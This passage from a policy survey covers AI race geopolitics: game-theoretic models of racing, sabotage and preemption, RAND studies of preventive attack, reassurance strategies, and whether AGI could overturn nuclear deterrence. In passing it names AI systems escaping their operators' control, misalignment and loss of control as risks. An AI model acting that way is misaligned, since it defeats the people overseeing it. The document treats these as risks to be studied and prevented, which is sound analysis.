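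They think the regime's stability depends on three things: how well countries can see each other's AI projects, how well they can sabotage them, and the "breakout time", or how long a country would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. Rivals must be able to detect a violation and respond before that time runs out. If detection took two months and a response one more, rivals could respond in time to a country that needed a year to break out, but not to one that needed ten weeks.

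Countries could improve these conditions together. They could allow more monitoring, as the Treaty on Open Skies did by permitting unarmed reconnaissance flights. They could also lengthen the breakout time by dismantling data centres and chip factories, as naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. But if AI systems could already automate AI research, even a country with few chips might break out quickly. Barnett and Scher suggest that countries might then have to delete those systems and return to weaker ones. Proving that no copies remained would be very difficult.

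The right level of computer security is also hard to achieve. It must keep terrorists and other private groups from stealing dangerous AI, but still let rival governments see into a project and disrupt it. Such a level may exist, because those governments have better hackers than most private groups. But it would shift as both sides' methods improved, and a company protecting its secrets has no reason to aim for it.

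Sabotage may also become harder with repetition. Each attack can teach the victim how to prevent the next one, and Barnett and Scher worry that the number of usable methods could fall to zero. Even if the success rate of sabotage stayed constant, it might not hold back a determined state for long. If sabotage had a 90 percent chance of stopping each of the state's attempts, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of seven attempts would succeed would be 52 percent.

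Barnett and Scher rate the regime's risk of war as high, the same as for an American national project. They rate its risk of losing control of AI as medium, because the threat of sabotage would slow development. They rate that risk as high for the national project and for light regulation. These ratings are their own judgements rather than the output of a model. They rate both risks as low for a coordinated halt, though they admit it would be hard to bring about.

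Barnett and Scher prefer the halt partly because sabotage would not remove every reason to hurry. Even if the United States and China could convince each other that neither would seek military dominance, both might still rush to build superintelligence for economic gain and lose control of it. But a halt would need much of the same monitoring and limits on computing power that would make a sabotage regime stable, so they see a possible path from a sabotage regime to a halt.

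## Race models in which states can attack or sabotage

A modeller can include war in an AI race by lowering the payoffs of outcomes in which somebody races, as Katzke and Futerman did, or by making attack a move that players can choose. Under the first approach, no player decides to start a war, so the model cannot show when a state would attack or whether a threat would hold its rival back. The second approach requires the modeller to specify what an attack achieves and whether the victim can respond. Formal models from 2025 and 2026 differ on this point and on whether danger restrains a race.

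### War as a cost of racing

Abraham and colleagues published their model at RAND, an American policy research organisation. Two countries choose at the same time between a baseline and an accelerated programme, and exactly one of them will build AGI. The country that builds it gets A, and the other gets a smaller benefit, B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of building it. If only one accelerates, the slower country builds it with probability x, which is below one half.

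If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c when AGI arrives. This covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers. Country 1 therefore expects these payoffs:

| Country 1's choice | Country 2 chooses baseline | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Accelerated | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

When Country 2 chooses baseline, Country 1 gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c by accelerating rather than choosing baseline. When Country 2 accelerates, Country 1 bears the cost c whatever it does, so it gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) by accelerating, which is always positive.

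Suppose A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25. Accelerating is then worth 2 before the cost, and the result depends on whether c is above or below 2:

| Shared cost, c | Both baseline | Accelerates alone | Both accelerate | Only the other accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

In the first row, each country does better to accelerate whatever the other does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. In the second row, mutual restraint and a race are both stable, as in the trust dilemma. A greater fear of war can therefore make restraint possible, but however great that fear is, a country will not hold back if it expects its rival to accelerate.

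This is a rough way to represent preventive war. The expected loss from war comes when AGI arrives, whereas a preventive attack would come earlier and might stop AGI from arriving. The loss is also independent of the prize, though rivals have more reason to attack when the winner stands to gain more. Abraham and colleagues list this independence among the assumptions that later work could change. If the expected loss were instead a fixed fraction k of the gap between A and B, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma whenever k was below 0.5 − x. With x = 0.25, restraint would be stable only if each country's expected loss from war exceeded a quarter of the gap, whatever the size of the prize.

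In a second version of the model, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and they earn smaller returns from ordinary AI progress before then. Restraint can then survive even in a prisoner's dilemma, when each country threatens to accelerate permanently if the other ever accelerates. Suppose c = 1 and, in a round without AGI, a country earns 1 if both hold back, 1.5 if it accelerates alone and 0.5 if the other accelerates. The threat works as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below 50 percent. Above that, there are too few later rounds to punish a country that accelerates. Quick sabotage might still do so in time, but the countries in this model can punish only by racing.

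### Hostility as a reason to race

Roussel and colleagues also leave out attacks, but hostility has the opposite effect in their model. A frontrunner and a laggard each choose whether to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and each state loses C if a superintelligence is uncontrolled. W, the winner's advantage, lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the states are more hostile or when victory turns into military power more quickly.

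A state that pauses takes every precaution, so nobody loses control if it wins. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but creates a 15 percent chance of disaster if it does. When both states make the same choice, the frontrunner's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead and σ determines how easily luck can overcome a lead. Racing against a state that pauses multiplies the racer's odds of winning by e^B, where B = 0.15/σ. With σ = 0.1, a state that starts level with its rival raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent by racing while the rival pauses.

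Each state has two thresholds for C. If ℓ is its chance of losing when both make the same choice, it prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival when

C ≥ Wℓ(1 − e^(−B))/0.15 − 1

and to pause even against a racing rival when

C ≥ 0.85Wℓ(e^B − 1)/0.15 − 1.

With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas give these minimum values of C:

| Frontrunner's lead, Δ | Frontrunner pauses if laggard pauses | Frontrunner pauses even if laggard races | Laggard pauses if frontrunner pauses | Laggard pauses even if frontrunner races |
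|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

If the lead is 0.1 and C is 2, the laggard races whatever the frontrunner does, and the frontrunner responds by racing too. At the same lead, a joint pause and a race are both stable if C is 3. If C is 5, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then prefers to pause as well.

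A longer lead makes the frontrunner more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. When the lead is 0.2 and C is 2, the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.

Lower hostility makes a pause easier. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the cost at which the laggard will join a pause falls from 2.8 to about 1.7 when the lead is 0.1. In the RAND model, by contrast, adding the danger of war to c favours restraint. The results differ because Abraham and colleagues treat conflict as a consequence of racing that harms both countries, while Roussel and colleagues treat domination as a harm to the loser alone. A real race could involve both harms, and the balance between them would determine whether hostility speeds it up or slows it down.

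In Roussel and colleagues' formula, one of the two states always wins, so σ measures the role of luck, although they describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. They find that a higher σ makes a pause more attractive. Doubling σ to 0.2 cuts the thresholds for evenly matched states from 1.6 to 0.8 and from 8.9 to 2.2, because racing then adds less to a state's chance of winning.

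### Sabotage as a move

In June 2026 Philip Root, writing for RAND, modelled a contest in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth. But if the game is played only once, it is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries choose sabotage.

The following payoffs are illustrative rather than Root's own. Each country gets 6 if neither sabotages the other. A country gains 2 by sabotaging its rival and loses 5 if its rival sabotages it. The first number in each cell is the American payoff.

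| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States cooperates | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| United States sabotages | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

The United States does better to sabotage whether China cooperates (a payoff of 8 rather than 6) or sabotages (3 rather than 1). The same is true for China, so both sabotage and get 3, when each would have got 6 if both had cooperated.

In Root's one-shot game, both countries carry out sabotage and neither is deterred. Hendrycks and colleagues instead want a standoff under MAIM in which threats work perfectly, so nobody has to carry them out. Root's result does not refute MAIM, because a threat has the form "if you do this, I will do that", and players who each move once, at the same time, cannot respond to each other.

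However, the result identifies a condition that MAIM needs. For deterrence to work, a state must convince its rival that the rival will be sabotaged if it makes a bid but not if it holds back. If the state benefits from sabotage even when the rival holds back, as it does in the table, the rival gains no safety by stopping and has little reason to do so.

Root then adds repeated play, "wonder weapons" that might come from an AGI breakthrough, and preemptive strikes, each of which makes the contest less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising because repetition usually helps players cooperate, as it can in the second version of Abraham and colleagues' model. With the illustrative payoffs, if each country threatened to answer any sabotage with permanent sabotage, cooperation would be stable as long as the countries valued the next round at least 40 percent as much as the present one.

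That calculation assumes every round is the same. If sabotage in one round leaves the victim weaker in the next, the victim may be unable to punish it, and each country has a reason to act before the other does. This is the problem of shifting power that Powell described. The chance of a wonder weapon makes this problem worse. If it raised the payoff for sabotaging a cooperative rival from 8 to 20, the countries would have to value the next round at least 82 percent as much as the present one for cooperation to last.

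Fear of an attack by the other side also motivates preemptive strikes. Suppose, again for illustration, that each country gets 6 if neither strikes and −3 if both do, while a country that strikes alone gets 4 and its victim gets −10. Neither country wants to strike a rival that will hold back, but a country does better to strike if it thinks there is more than a 22 percent chance that its rival will.

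In the last version of his model, Root adds the risks of misuse, misalignment (AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend) and proliferation, all of which can harm a country even when it is winning the race. He finds that these risks could create conditions for countries to cooperate to stop the technology from spreading.

How much cooperation such risks support depends on what triggers them. In the illustrative game, suppose sabotage leads to hurried work or leaked AI models, with an expected loss of 3 to each country. If the loss is the same whether one country sabotages or both do, a lone saboteur gets 5 and two saboteurs get 0 each. Mutual cooperation and mutual sabotage are then both stable. If each country's sabotage adds a separate loss of 3 to both countries, two saboteurs get −3 each, and a country does better to cooperate even if its rival doesn't.

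A greater risk of misalignment could instead strengthen the case for sabotage if the rival's project is reckless and sabotage would stop it from causing a disaster. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on this motive of preventing a disaster.

### Preemption without an attack

Root uses "preemptive" to describe attacks, but economists who study technology races use "preemption" to mean moving before a competitor to win the prize. Tan (2026) uses the word this way in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In his model, first posted in December 2025, two states decide when to deploy AGI, and neither can interfere with the other's project.

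AGI is worth V and costs I to deploy. With probability π it is safe, and otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each state D. The state that deploys first is the leader, and the other, the follower, gets a share S of the value, which Tan expects to be close to zero. Their payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it cancels out when the state compares the two. The state prefers to lead once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however large the disaster would be.

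D does affect whether deployment is worthwhile in itself, because the leader breaks even only when V reaches (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", where a state deploys although it expects to lose by doing so. A worse possible disaster (a larger D) raises the upper threshold but not the lower one, so the region grows.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. There, π is the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, V is the value of doing so, and D is the damage if the strike fails. A state that waits survives and gets 0, so it strikes only if V exceeds V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π. With I = 1, D = 100 and S = 0, the thresholds are:

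| Probability of success, π | Deploy AGI before the rival | Break even on AGI | Launch a nuclear first strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 102 | 102 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 12.2 | 12.2 |

The last two columns are identical because the formulas are the same when S = 0. AGI and nuclear war therefore differ in this model only in what a state gets by waiting. If a state waits in the nuclear case, nobody fires, whereas in the AGI case its rival deploys at once, with the same risk of disaster.

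Suppose V = 50 and π = 0.5. A state expects 25 − 50 − 1 = −26 if it deploys first and −50 if it lets its rival deploy, so it deploys. If waiting meant that neither state deployed, it would get 0 and would prefer to wait.

A small extension of the model covers the cases in between. Let r be the probability that the rival deploys if the state waits, and keep S at 0. The state then deploys when V exceeds (I + (1 − r)(1 − π)D)/π, so the size of the disaster, D, is irrelevant only if the rival is certain to deploy. With π = 0.5, the threshold is 2 if r is 100 percent, 12 if r is 90 percent, and 52 if r is 50 percent.

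Tan's contrast between AI and nuclear weapons therefore rests partly on assuming that a nuclear rival holds its fire while an AI rival shows no restraint. He defends the assumption about AI by saying that his model begins after the race is under way, whereas Abraham and colleagues study the choice to enter it. Their results agree with his once the race is under way, since c also cancels out in their model when the rival accelerates.

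In Tan's model, the chance π that AGI is safe rises with the time τ spent on safety research, according to π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the speed of learning. If λ is 0.5 per year, the chance of a safe system is 39 percent after one year and 92 percent after five. But the thresholds compare leading and following at a single moment, so they leave out the safety that both states would gain from a longer wait.

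The disaster term D also stops cancelling out if each state thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's, though at least one of them must then be mistaken. If S = 0, a state with this belief deploys when V exceeds (I − D(π_self − π_rival))/π_self. With I = 1, D = 100, and a 55 percent chance of safety for its own system against 50 percent for its rival's, the threshold is about −7. The state would deploy even if AGI had no economic value, to keep its rival from going first, so a worse disaster speeds up the race.

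Tan proposes two remedies. The first is to share the prize, which reduces the gain from going first as the follower's share approaches one half. But with I = 1, D = 100 and π = 0.5, the two thresholds meet only when the follower's share reaches about 49.5 percent, so the shares must be almost equal to remove the suicide region. The second, private liability for a disaster, is hard to apply to the sovereign states in his model, since no court could reliably make a state with dominant AGI pay.

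The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* presents the suicide region to a policy audience and warns against relying on deterrence, arguing that building more chips and bigger models does not create stability. The warning is reasonable for deterrence through greater AI strength, but it does not settle whether sabotage can deter, because the states in Tan's model cannot sabotage each other.

Adding an attack option would make the decision depend on the size of the disaster. Suppose the follower could attack to stop its rival's deployment, which would lower its own payoff by k and leave neither state with AGI. With S = 0, it would rather attack than let its rival deploy if k were less than (1 − π)D, which is 50 when π = 0.5 and D = 100. If V were 50, it could also deploy first, with an expected payoff of −26, so it would attack only if k were below 26. A worse disaster would not affect the choice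 between leading and following, but it would make attacking more attractive relative to both.

### Which assumption decides the result

| Model | Moves | How conflict enters | Main result | Assumption that drives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | Baseline or accelerated development | Part of a cost that both countries pay if either accelerates | Restraint can be stable if c exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B) | A country can avoid the cost only if its rival also holds back |
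| Roussel and colleagues | Race or pause | Hostility increases the loser's loss | Both states pause if an uncontrolled superintelligence is costly enough | A state that pauses may still win, and then nobody loses control |
| Root | Cooperate or sabotage, with preemptive strikes in a later version | The players choose it | Mutual sabotage, unless shared risks make cooperation worthwhile | Sabotage pays whatever the rival does |
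| Tan | Deploy AGI or let the rival do so | Neither state can attack | The size of the disaster does not delay deployment | The rival deploys at once, and its system is equally risky |

The models disagree largely because they differ on whether one state's restraint lowers the risk of disaster. In Tan's model it doesn't, because the rival deploys a system that is just as dangerous. In Roussel and colleagues' model it can, even when the rival races, because a pausing state that starts level still has an 18 percent chance of winning. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, conclude that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each state. That conclusion depends on more than the size of the danger, because each state also has to believe that its own restraint would reduce the danger, directly or by persuading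 the other to hold back.

None of these four models is fitted to data. They show that certain choices are stable if the players have the assumed options and payoffs. Such a result can disprove a sweeping claim, such as that racing always serves a state's interest, because one consistent counterexample is enough, but it can't be used to estimate the chance of a race or an attack. As Roussel and colleagues explain, game theory identifies stable outcomes without predicting what the other player will do.

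Tan also places the present race inside the suicide region, but does not measure V, D or π. He notes that the race accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of catastrophe. That acceleration is equally consistent with his model, with a prisoner's dilemma, and with leaders not believing the warnings.

Roussel and colleagues use more evidence. They base the 15 percent risk of disaster on surveys of AI researchers, though they note that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 percent. Using 5 percent in their formulas would raise the cost C at which evenly matched rivals will pause together from 1.6 to 2.9. To argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, they cite opinion polls, open letters from researchers and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. These suggest that the public and some officials now see C as higher than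 before. They cannot show whether American or Chinese leaders put it above 1.6 or 2.9, and Roussel and colleagues think competition still dominates.

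## The case that preventive attack is unlikely and reassurance works better

Race models can show when a preventive attack would make sense, but not how likely a government is to launch one. In a May 2025 working paper, Burdette and Demelash of RAND concluded that AGI could tempt states to attack, but that the absolute probability of war was low. RAND's finished study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusion later that year.

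### What would push a government to attack

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the study's four variables in *Import AI 430*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research. They are:

- the expected shift in the balance of power
- how well each way of stopping the rival would work
- what each would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as a war or as extreme demands once the rival is stronger

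An attack is most likely when leaders expect a large shift in power that would expose them to a hostile rival, and think that force could prevent it with acceptable losses. Leaders would have to hold all these beliefs at once, so war can be unlikely even if each one is plausible. For example, if there were four such beliefs, and leaders had an independent 50 percent chance of holding each, they would hold all four about 6 percent of the time. The true figure would probably be higher, because leaders who expect AGI to be decisive also have more reason to fear what a rival that had it would demand.

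The last variable matters because a weaker state does not always expect mistreatment. Around 1900, Britain let the United States overtake it without a war, partly because British leaders did not think American power threatened their country's survival.

The study considers three scenarios and finds that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. The four variables may explain why. A state that already has AGI knows the technology works, and may have new weapons that make an attack more effective and retaliation less damaging. A state that is behind would have to attack a stronger rival with its existing weapons, based on a forecast.

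The inequality based on Fearon's model supports this finding only if AGI brings a large military advantage. With δ = 0.9, a state that is behind and whose chance of winning will fall from 40 to 5 percent fights unless war would destroy more than 72 percent of the prize. A monopolist whose chance will fall from 90 to 50 percent once its rival catches up tolerates slightly more destruction, up to 78 percent. If AGI gave the monopolist only a 70 percent chance of winning now, it would tolerate just 60 percent. The state that is behind would then have the stronger motive to attack, because waiting would leave it with a much smaller chance of winning than the monopolist would have.

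Supporters of MAIM worry mainly about a state that races ahead, and they rely on that state's rivals to sabotage it. If the RAND finding is right, the leader may be more likely to attack than its rivals, and the leader could be the United States.

The study also finds that an attack is most likely if leaders think AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the first state to build it to gain a lasting lead. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) similarly reports that participants in RAND exercises on the American response to AGI recommended more aggressive action if they thought AGI would favour whoever built it first. Such action would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures.

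Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Telling leaders how powerful AI might become could help them prepare, but it could also make them more willing to attack.

### The decision not to bomb China's nuclear programme

The United States considered a preventive attack in 1963 and 1964, when China was close to building its first nuclear weapon. President Kennedy regarded a nuclear-armed China as a grave danger. In July 1963, Averell Harriman was in Moscow to negotiate a partial ban on nuclear tests. Kennedy told him to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials then studied options including air strikes and covert sabotage.

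Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack. China would have only a few weapons and would know that using them risked American retaliation. Bombers might miss facilities that American intelligence had not found, and China could rebuild the ones they hit.

On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack by the United States alone on China's nuclear facilities, preferring to let China test a bomb. They remained open to attacking if a war began for some other reason. They were also open to acting with the Soviet Union, but the Soviet ambassador gave them no encouragement. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

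Most of the RAND variables favoured restraint. The expected shift in power was modest, since the United States had nearly 30,000 nuclear weapons. An attack would have risked war with China and might only have delayed its bomb. American intelligence was also unreliable. In August 1964, analysts thought China was unlikely to test a bomb before the end of the year, because they did not realise that it already had enough enriched uranium.

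A state losing an AI race might be less patient. The United States could accept a Chinese bomb because its own deterrent would still work, but a state that expected a rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage would fear losing its deterrent altogether. The American decision is closer to that of an AI leader deciding whether to let a rival catch up, although the United States had no monopoly to protect, since three other countries already had the bomb.

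In 1969 the Soviet Union sounded out American officials about attacking nuclear sites in China, which already had nuclear weapons, but did not attack. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and both Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear programme in 2025. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when they were attacked. This record suggests that the United States and China would hesitate to bomb each other's data centres, but a country without a nuclear deterrent has less reason to expect such restraint. These cases also concern open attacks, and covert sabotage of AI might carry much less risk.

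### Three ways to discourage an attack

Karl Mueller of RAND considers how governments could keep the risk low in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND produced with Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania. Mueller points out that a motive for war does not lead to war unless leaders also decide that using force is a good idea, and in the past 80 years they have seldom decided to go to war with another state.

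He also warns against assuming that China wants to stop American AI. China's leaders might be content to let American firms reach AGI first, then get the results by spying and put them to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private laboratory.

Mueller groups the ways to prevent an attack into three strategies, "protect and preempt", "threaten and respond", and "reassure and reward". A simple formula, which is not in his chapter, shows how they work. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p, and success would spare the attacker a harm G. The operation costs k. With probability a, the victim identifies the attacker and inflicts a punishment R. The attack is worthwhile if pG > k + aR. The table below uses k = 1 and R = 100.

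| Strategy | Chance of success, p | Harm avoided, G | Chance of identification, a | Expected gain | Expected cost | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100 | 20% | 50 | 21 | Yes |
| Better protection | 20% | 100 | 20% | 20 | 21 | No |
| Better identification of attackers | 50% | 100 | 50% | 50 | 51 | No |
| Reassurance | 50% | 40 | 20% | 20 | 21 | No |
| A little of each | 35% | 70 | 25% | 24.5 | 26 | No |

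Protection lowers p. A state can intercept attacks, hide or harden its facilities, and build spare capacity so that losing one site matters less. Most of these measures cost money in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever remains exposed. Protection also does little to deter very cheap attacks. If a hacking attempt costs 1 and nobody can trace it, even a 5 percent chance of avoiding a harm of 100 makes it worthwhile. The "preempt" part of the strategy involves damaging the rival's means of attack first, which could itself start a major war between the United States and China.

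Threats of retaliation increase the harm a state can expect to suffer if it attacks. They may be cheaper than protection because both countries already pay for powerful armed forces. But a state is unlikely to start a nuclear war over a small cyberattack, and its rival knows this. Red lines can make a threat clearer, but they also show an opponent how far it can safely go. Retaliation in kind may not deter a state whose own AI projects lag behind.

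Reassurance lowers G by making peace look less dangerous. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that started a disastrous war because it saw no acceptable future without one. To prevent similar desperation, the United States and China could develop some AI together, be more open about their projects, or deliberately leave AI facilities vulnerable. Mueller expects suspicion to fade slowly, and thinks a state's actions will count for more than its words. Rewards work best when they are ongoing and depend on good behaviour, so that neither side gains much by breaking the arrangement.

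Some of these measures conflict. A state cannot protect its data centres as well as possible and also leave them exposed to calm a rival, and sharing technology with a rival may reduce its suspicion but improve its ability to attack. Mueller therefore favours measures that help without undermining the others, such as spare capacity and better ways to identify attackers. He also advises a leading state with a nervous rival not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces.

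His view that resilience threatens nobody conflicts with the reasoning behind MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues want projects to remain vulnerable so that rivals can stop a bid for dominance. A state that relies on this option might see a well-protected American project as preparation for such a bid, even if every measure was purely defensive.

### Resilience in place of threats

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a February 2026 essay, Michael Mazarr, another RAND analyst, builds a strategy around resilience. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. Even a brilliant discovery might take years to test and turn into a product. He therefore sees no single moment that would give one state absolute power or justify a preventive attack. Mazarr worries more about an accumulation of smaller disasters, such as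 a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen or an AI system escaping its operators' control. Bombing a rival's data centres would do little to prevent most of these.

His proposal, "Resilient Equilibrium", has four parts:

- The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would cooperate against shared dangers such as AI-assisted bioterrorism.
- The United States would learn as much as possible about AI progress in China and elsewhere, and would watch for signs of misuse or loss of control.
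- It would keep investing in AI so that it did not fall far behind.
- It would protect its AI facilities and prepare the rest of society for AI-related disasters, for example by improving cybersecurity and making critical infrastructure harder to disable.

Mazarr argues that this resembles the Cold War nuclear standoff more than MAIM does, because it would give each side something like a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after being attacked first.

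A promise not to attack AI projects is a bigger concession for the state that is behind, because it gives up a possible last resort that the leader may not need. Beijing could also see continued American investment as racing, although Mazarr intends it to prevent the fear of falling behind. His proposal works best if neither side gets far ahead. He admits that leaders might think differently if a single profound threshold appeared, but he expects gradual progress to be visible enough to calm them.

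*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) depends less on a forecast of how AGI will arrive. Its goals are for the United States to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep its long-term options open, not to win the race or slow it down. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it before responding. AGI Rideout applies this idea by having the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to withstand attack and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons as they appear.

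A country that could counter new weapons would have less reason to start a war over a rival's AI. But defences take time to build, and a rival might expect to lose its ability to disable American projects. Like any other shift in power, this could encourage an early attack. Resilience to sabotage also protects the leader's progress. If both countries could survive sabotage but only one could counter the other's new weapons, the weaker country could no longer stop the stronger one and would be little safer.

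### Showing that a leader would not dominate

Patell and Guest address the fear that remains if one country does pull ahead. In their signalling games, a promise not to "trample" rivals is hard to believe when the leader would gain a lot by breaking it. They therefore propose combining many measures, and expect none to be enough alone. They describe the last three in the table as speculative and politically very unlikely today.

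| Measure | How it might reassure a rival | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Public promises and regular diplomacy | They make intentions clearer and a broken promise embarrassing | Words are cheap, and a dominant state may not care about its reputation |
| Respect for other states' sovereignty written into the rules for AI systems | The systems would be less willing to help with domination | Developers cannot make AI systems refuse reliably |
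| Chips that block certain AI capabilities | The systems would lack the most threatening skills | The technology may take years, and general research could still produce weapons |
| Senior officials with a record of restraint | Decision-makers would be less likely to start a war | Officials can leave or change their minds |
| More congressional control over the use of force | A president would find it harder to attack alone | A fast or covert attack might escape the rules |
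| American AI chips in another country | The host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise | The chips might be worth less than domination |
| "Active shields", weapons that work only against an aggressor | The United States could not use them to strike first | Either side might trick the sensors, or build ordinary weapons too |
| Automatic loss of important assets after an American first strike | Attacking would carry a built-in penalty | An adversary might fake the trigger |

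A developer can write respect for sovereignty into a model specification, the document that sets out how its AI should behave. This might have some value as a signal even if the government could get around it. To rule out domination, however, the United States would have to prove that its known systems would always refuse to help with it and that it had no secret systems. It would also have to control the inventions that came out of ordinary AI research and make sure that each system refused to build a successor without the same limits. Patell and Guest warn that permanent limits could be dangerous, because developers may need to correct an AI system's goals and someone might lock in bad ones.

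Institutional checks have gaps too. A bill introduced in 2014 would have required consultation with Congress before a significant armed conflict, defined as combat involving members of the armed forces for more than a week. An AI-enabled first strike might involve no soldiers and end much sooner. Exceptions in the law on covert action could also keep most of Congress uninformed indefinitely. Patell and Guest suggest closing such gaps and allowing more oversight of secret weapons programmes that use AI. But new rules for such weapons might alarm a rival by suggesting that the United States expected to have them soon.

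Placing American chips in foreign custody would create a more concrete penalty for attacking than embarrassment. The United States could leave the chips there indefinitely because it could still use them remotely. If the deposit were temporary, it could wait to get the chips back and then attack. A powerful aggressor might try to recapture the chips, but it would have to attack their host and its original target at the same time.

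### Whether partial reassurance is enough

Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend MAIM, reject trust as a basis for stability because states cannot be sure that rivals won't use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest reply that this overlooks the possibility of building trust deliberately. They concede that their measures would probably not reassure a rival that was sure the United States would gain a decisive advantage and would want to use it. A real rival would be less sure of both, so smaller changes in its beliefs could matter.

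Suppose a rival sees a 40 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would be the one to get it, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then use it to trample others. Multiplied together, these give a 12 percent risk of being trampled. If being trampled would be ten times as bad as a preventive war, the rival attacks when that risk is above 10 percent. American restraint that cut the chance of misuse from 60 to 40 percent would lower the risk to 8 percent and prevent the war. If the rival were certain that the United States would gain the advantage, the same restraint would leave a 40 percent risk, and the rival would still attack.

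Promises may also need to last only a limited time. If a rival expects to catch up within a few years, restraining the leader until then could be enough. MAIM requires trust too, since a state that stops its project must believe that its rivals won't sabotage it anyway.

Partial reassurance is much less useful against sabotage that would do the rival little harm. If a covert operation would harm the rival only a hundredth as much as being trampled, and had an even chance of removing the danger, it would be worthwhile whenever the risk of being trampled was above 2 percent. In the example, reassurance prevented a war by lowering that risk to 8 percent, which would still leave the rival with good reason to try sabotage. Mueller similarly expects major wars to be the easiest attacks to deter, and warns that smaller attacks could escalate.

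## Would the winner gain decisive power, and do leaders believe it?

A rival needs reassurance only if it expects the leader of the AI race to become much stronger. Every argument for preventive attack depends on the same expectation, because under the condition based on Fearon's model, a state fights when it expects its own power to fall far and fast. Advanced AI might or might not shift power that much, and governments might overestimate or underestimate the shift.

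### What AI would have to achieve

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller lists four kinds of power that advocates of AGI have said it could bring:

- attacks, including cyberattacks, that other states cannot resist
- defences that would stop even a large nuclear strike
- explosive economic growth
- control over information strong enough to manipulate a rival's politics

To dominate a nuclear-armed rival, the leader would have to remove the rival's ability to retaliate. It might attempt the disarming strike that Aschenbrenner described, with a missile defence to intercept any surviving missiles. Or it might break into the rival's command system to block launch orders. Economic growth could pay for these efforts, and the leader might also be able to manipulate the people who control the weapons.

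### Why nuclear deterrence would probably survive

Fearon examines these possibilities in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, a chapter of the same collection. He concludes that AGI is unlikely to free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation, even if "AGI" includes superintelligence.

A disarming strike involves thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody can rehearse it against the real target. Fearon therefore doubts that even an AGI could reliably estimate the strike's chance of success. A calculation that is not in his chapter shows the difficulty. If a strike needs 1,000 independent steps to go right and each does so 99.9 percent of the time, it succeeds only 37 percent of the time. At 99.99 percent per step, it succeeds 90 percent of the time, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance of nuclear retaliation. Backup systems could improve these odds, but the attacker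 would have to trust them without a full test.

The defender can also make the task harder. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that while AI could help to find submarines and mobile missiles, it would also help to hide them. For example, underwater drones could imitate a submarine's signature, and fake images could mislead an enemy's satellites. The essay predicts that any advantage in finding or hiding weapons will be short-lived and hard to judge at the time.

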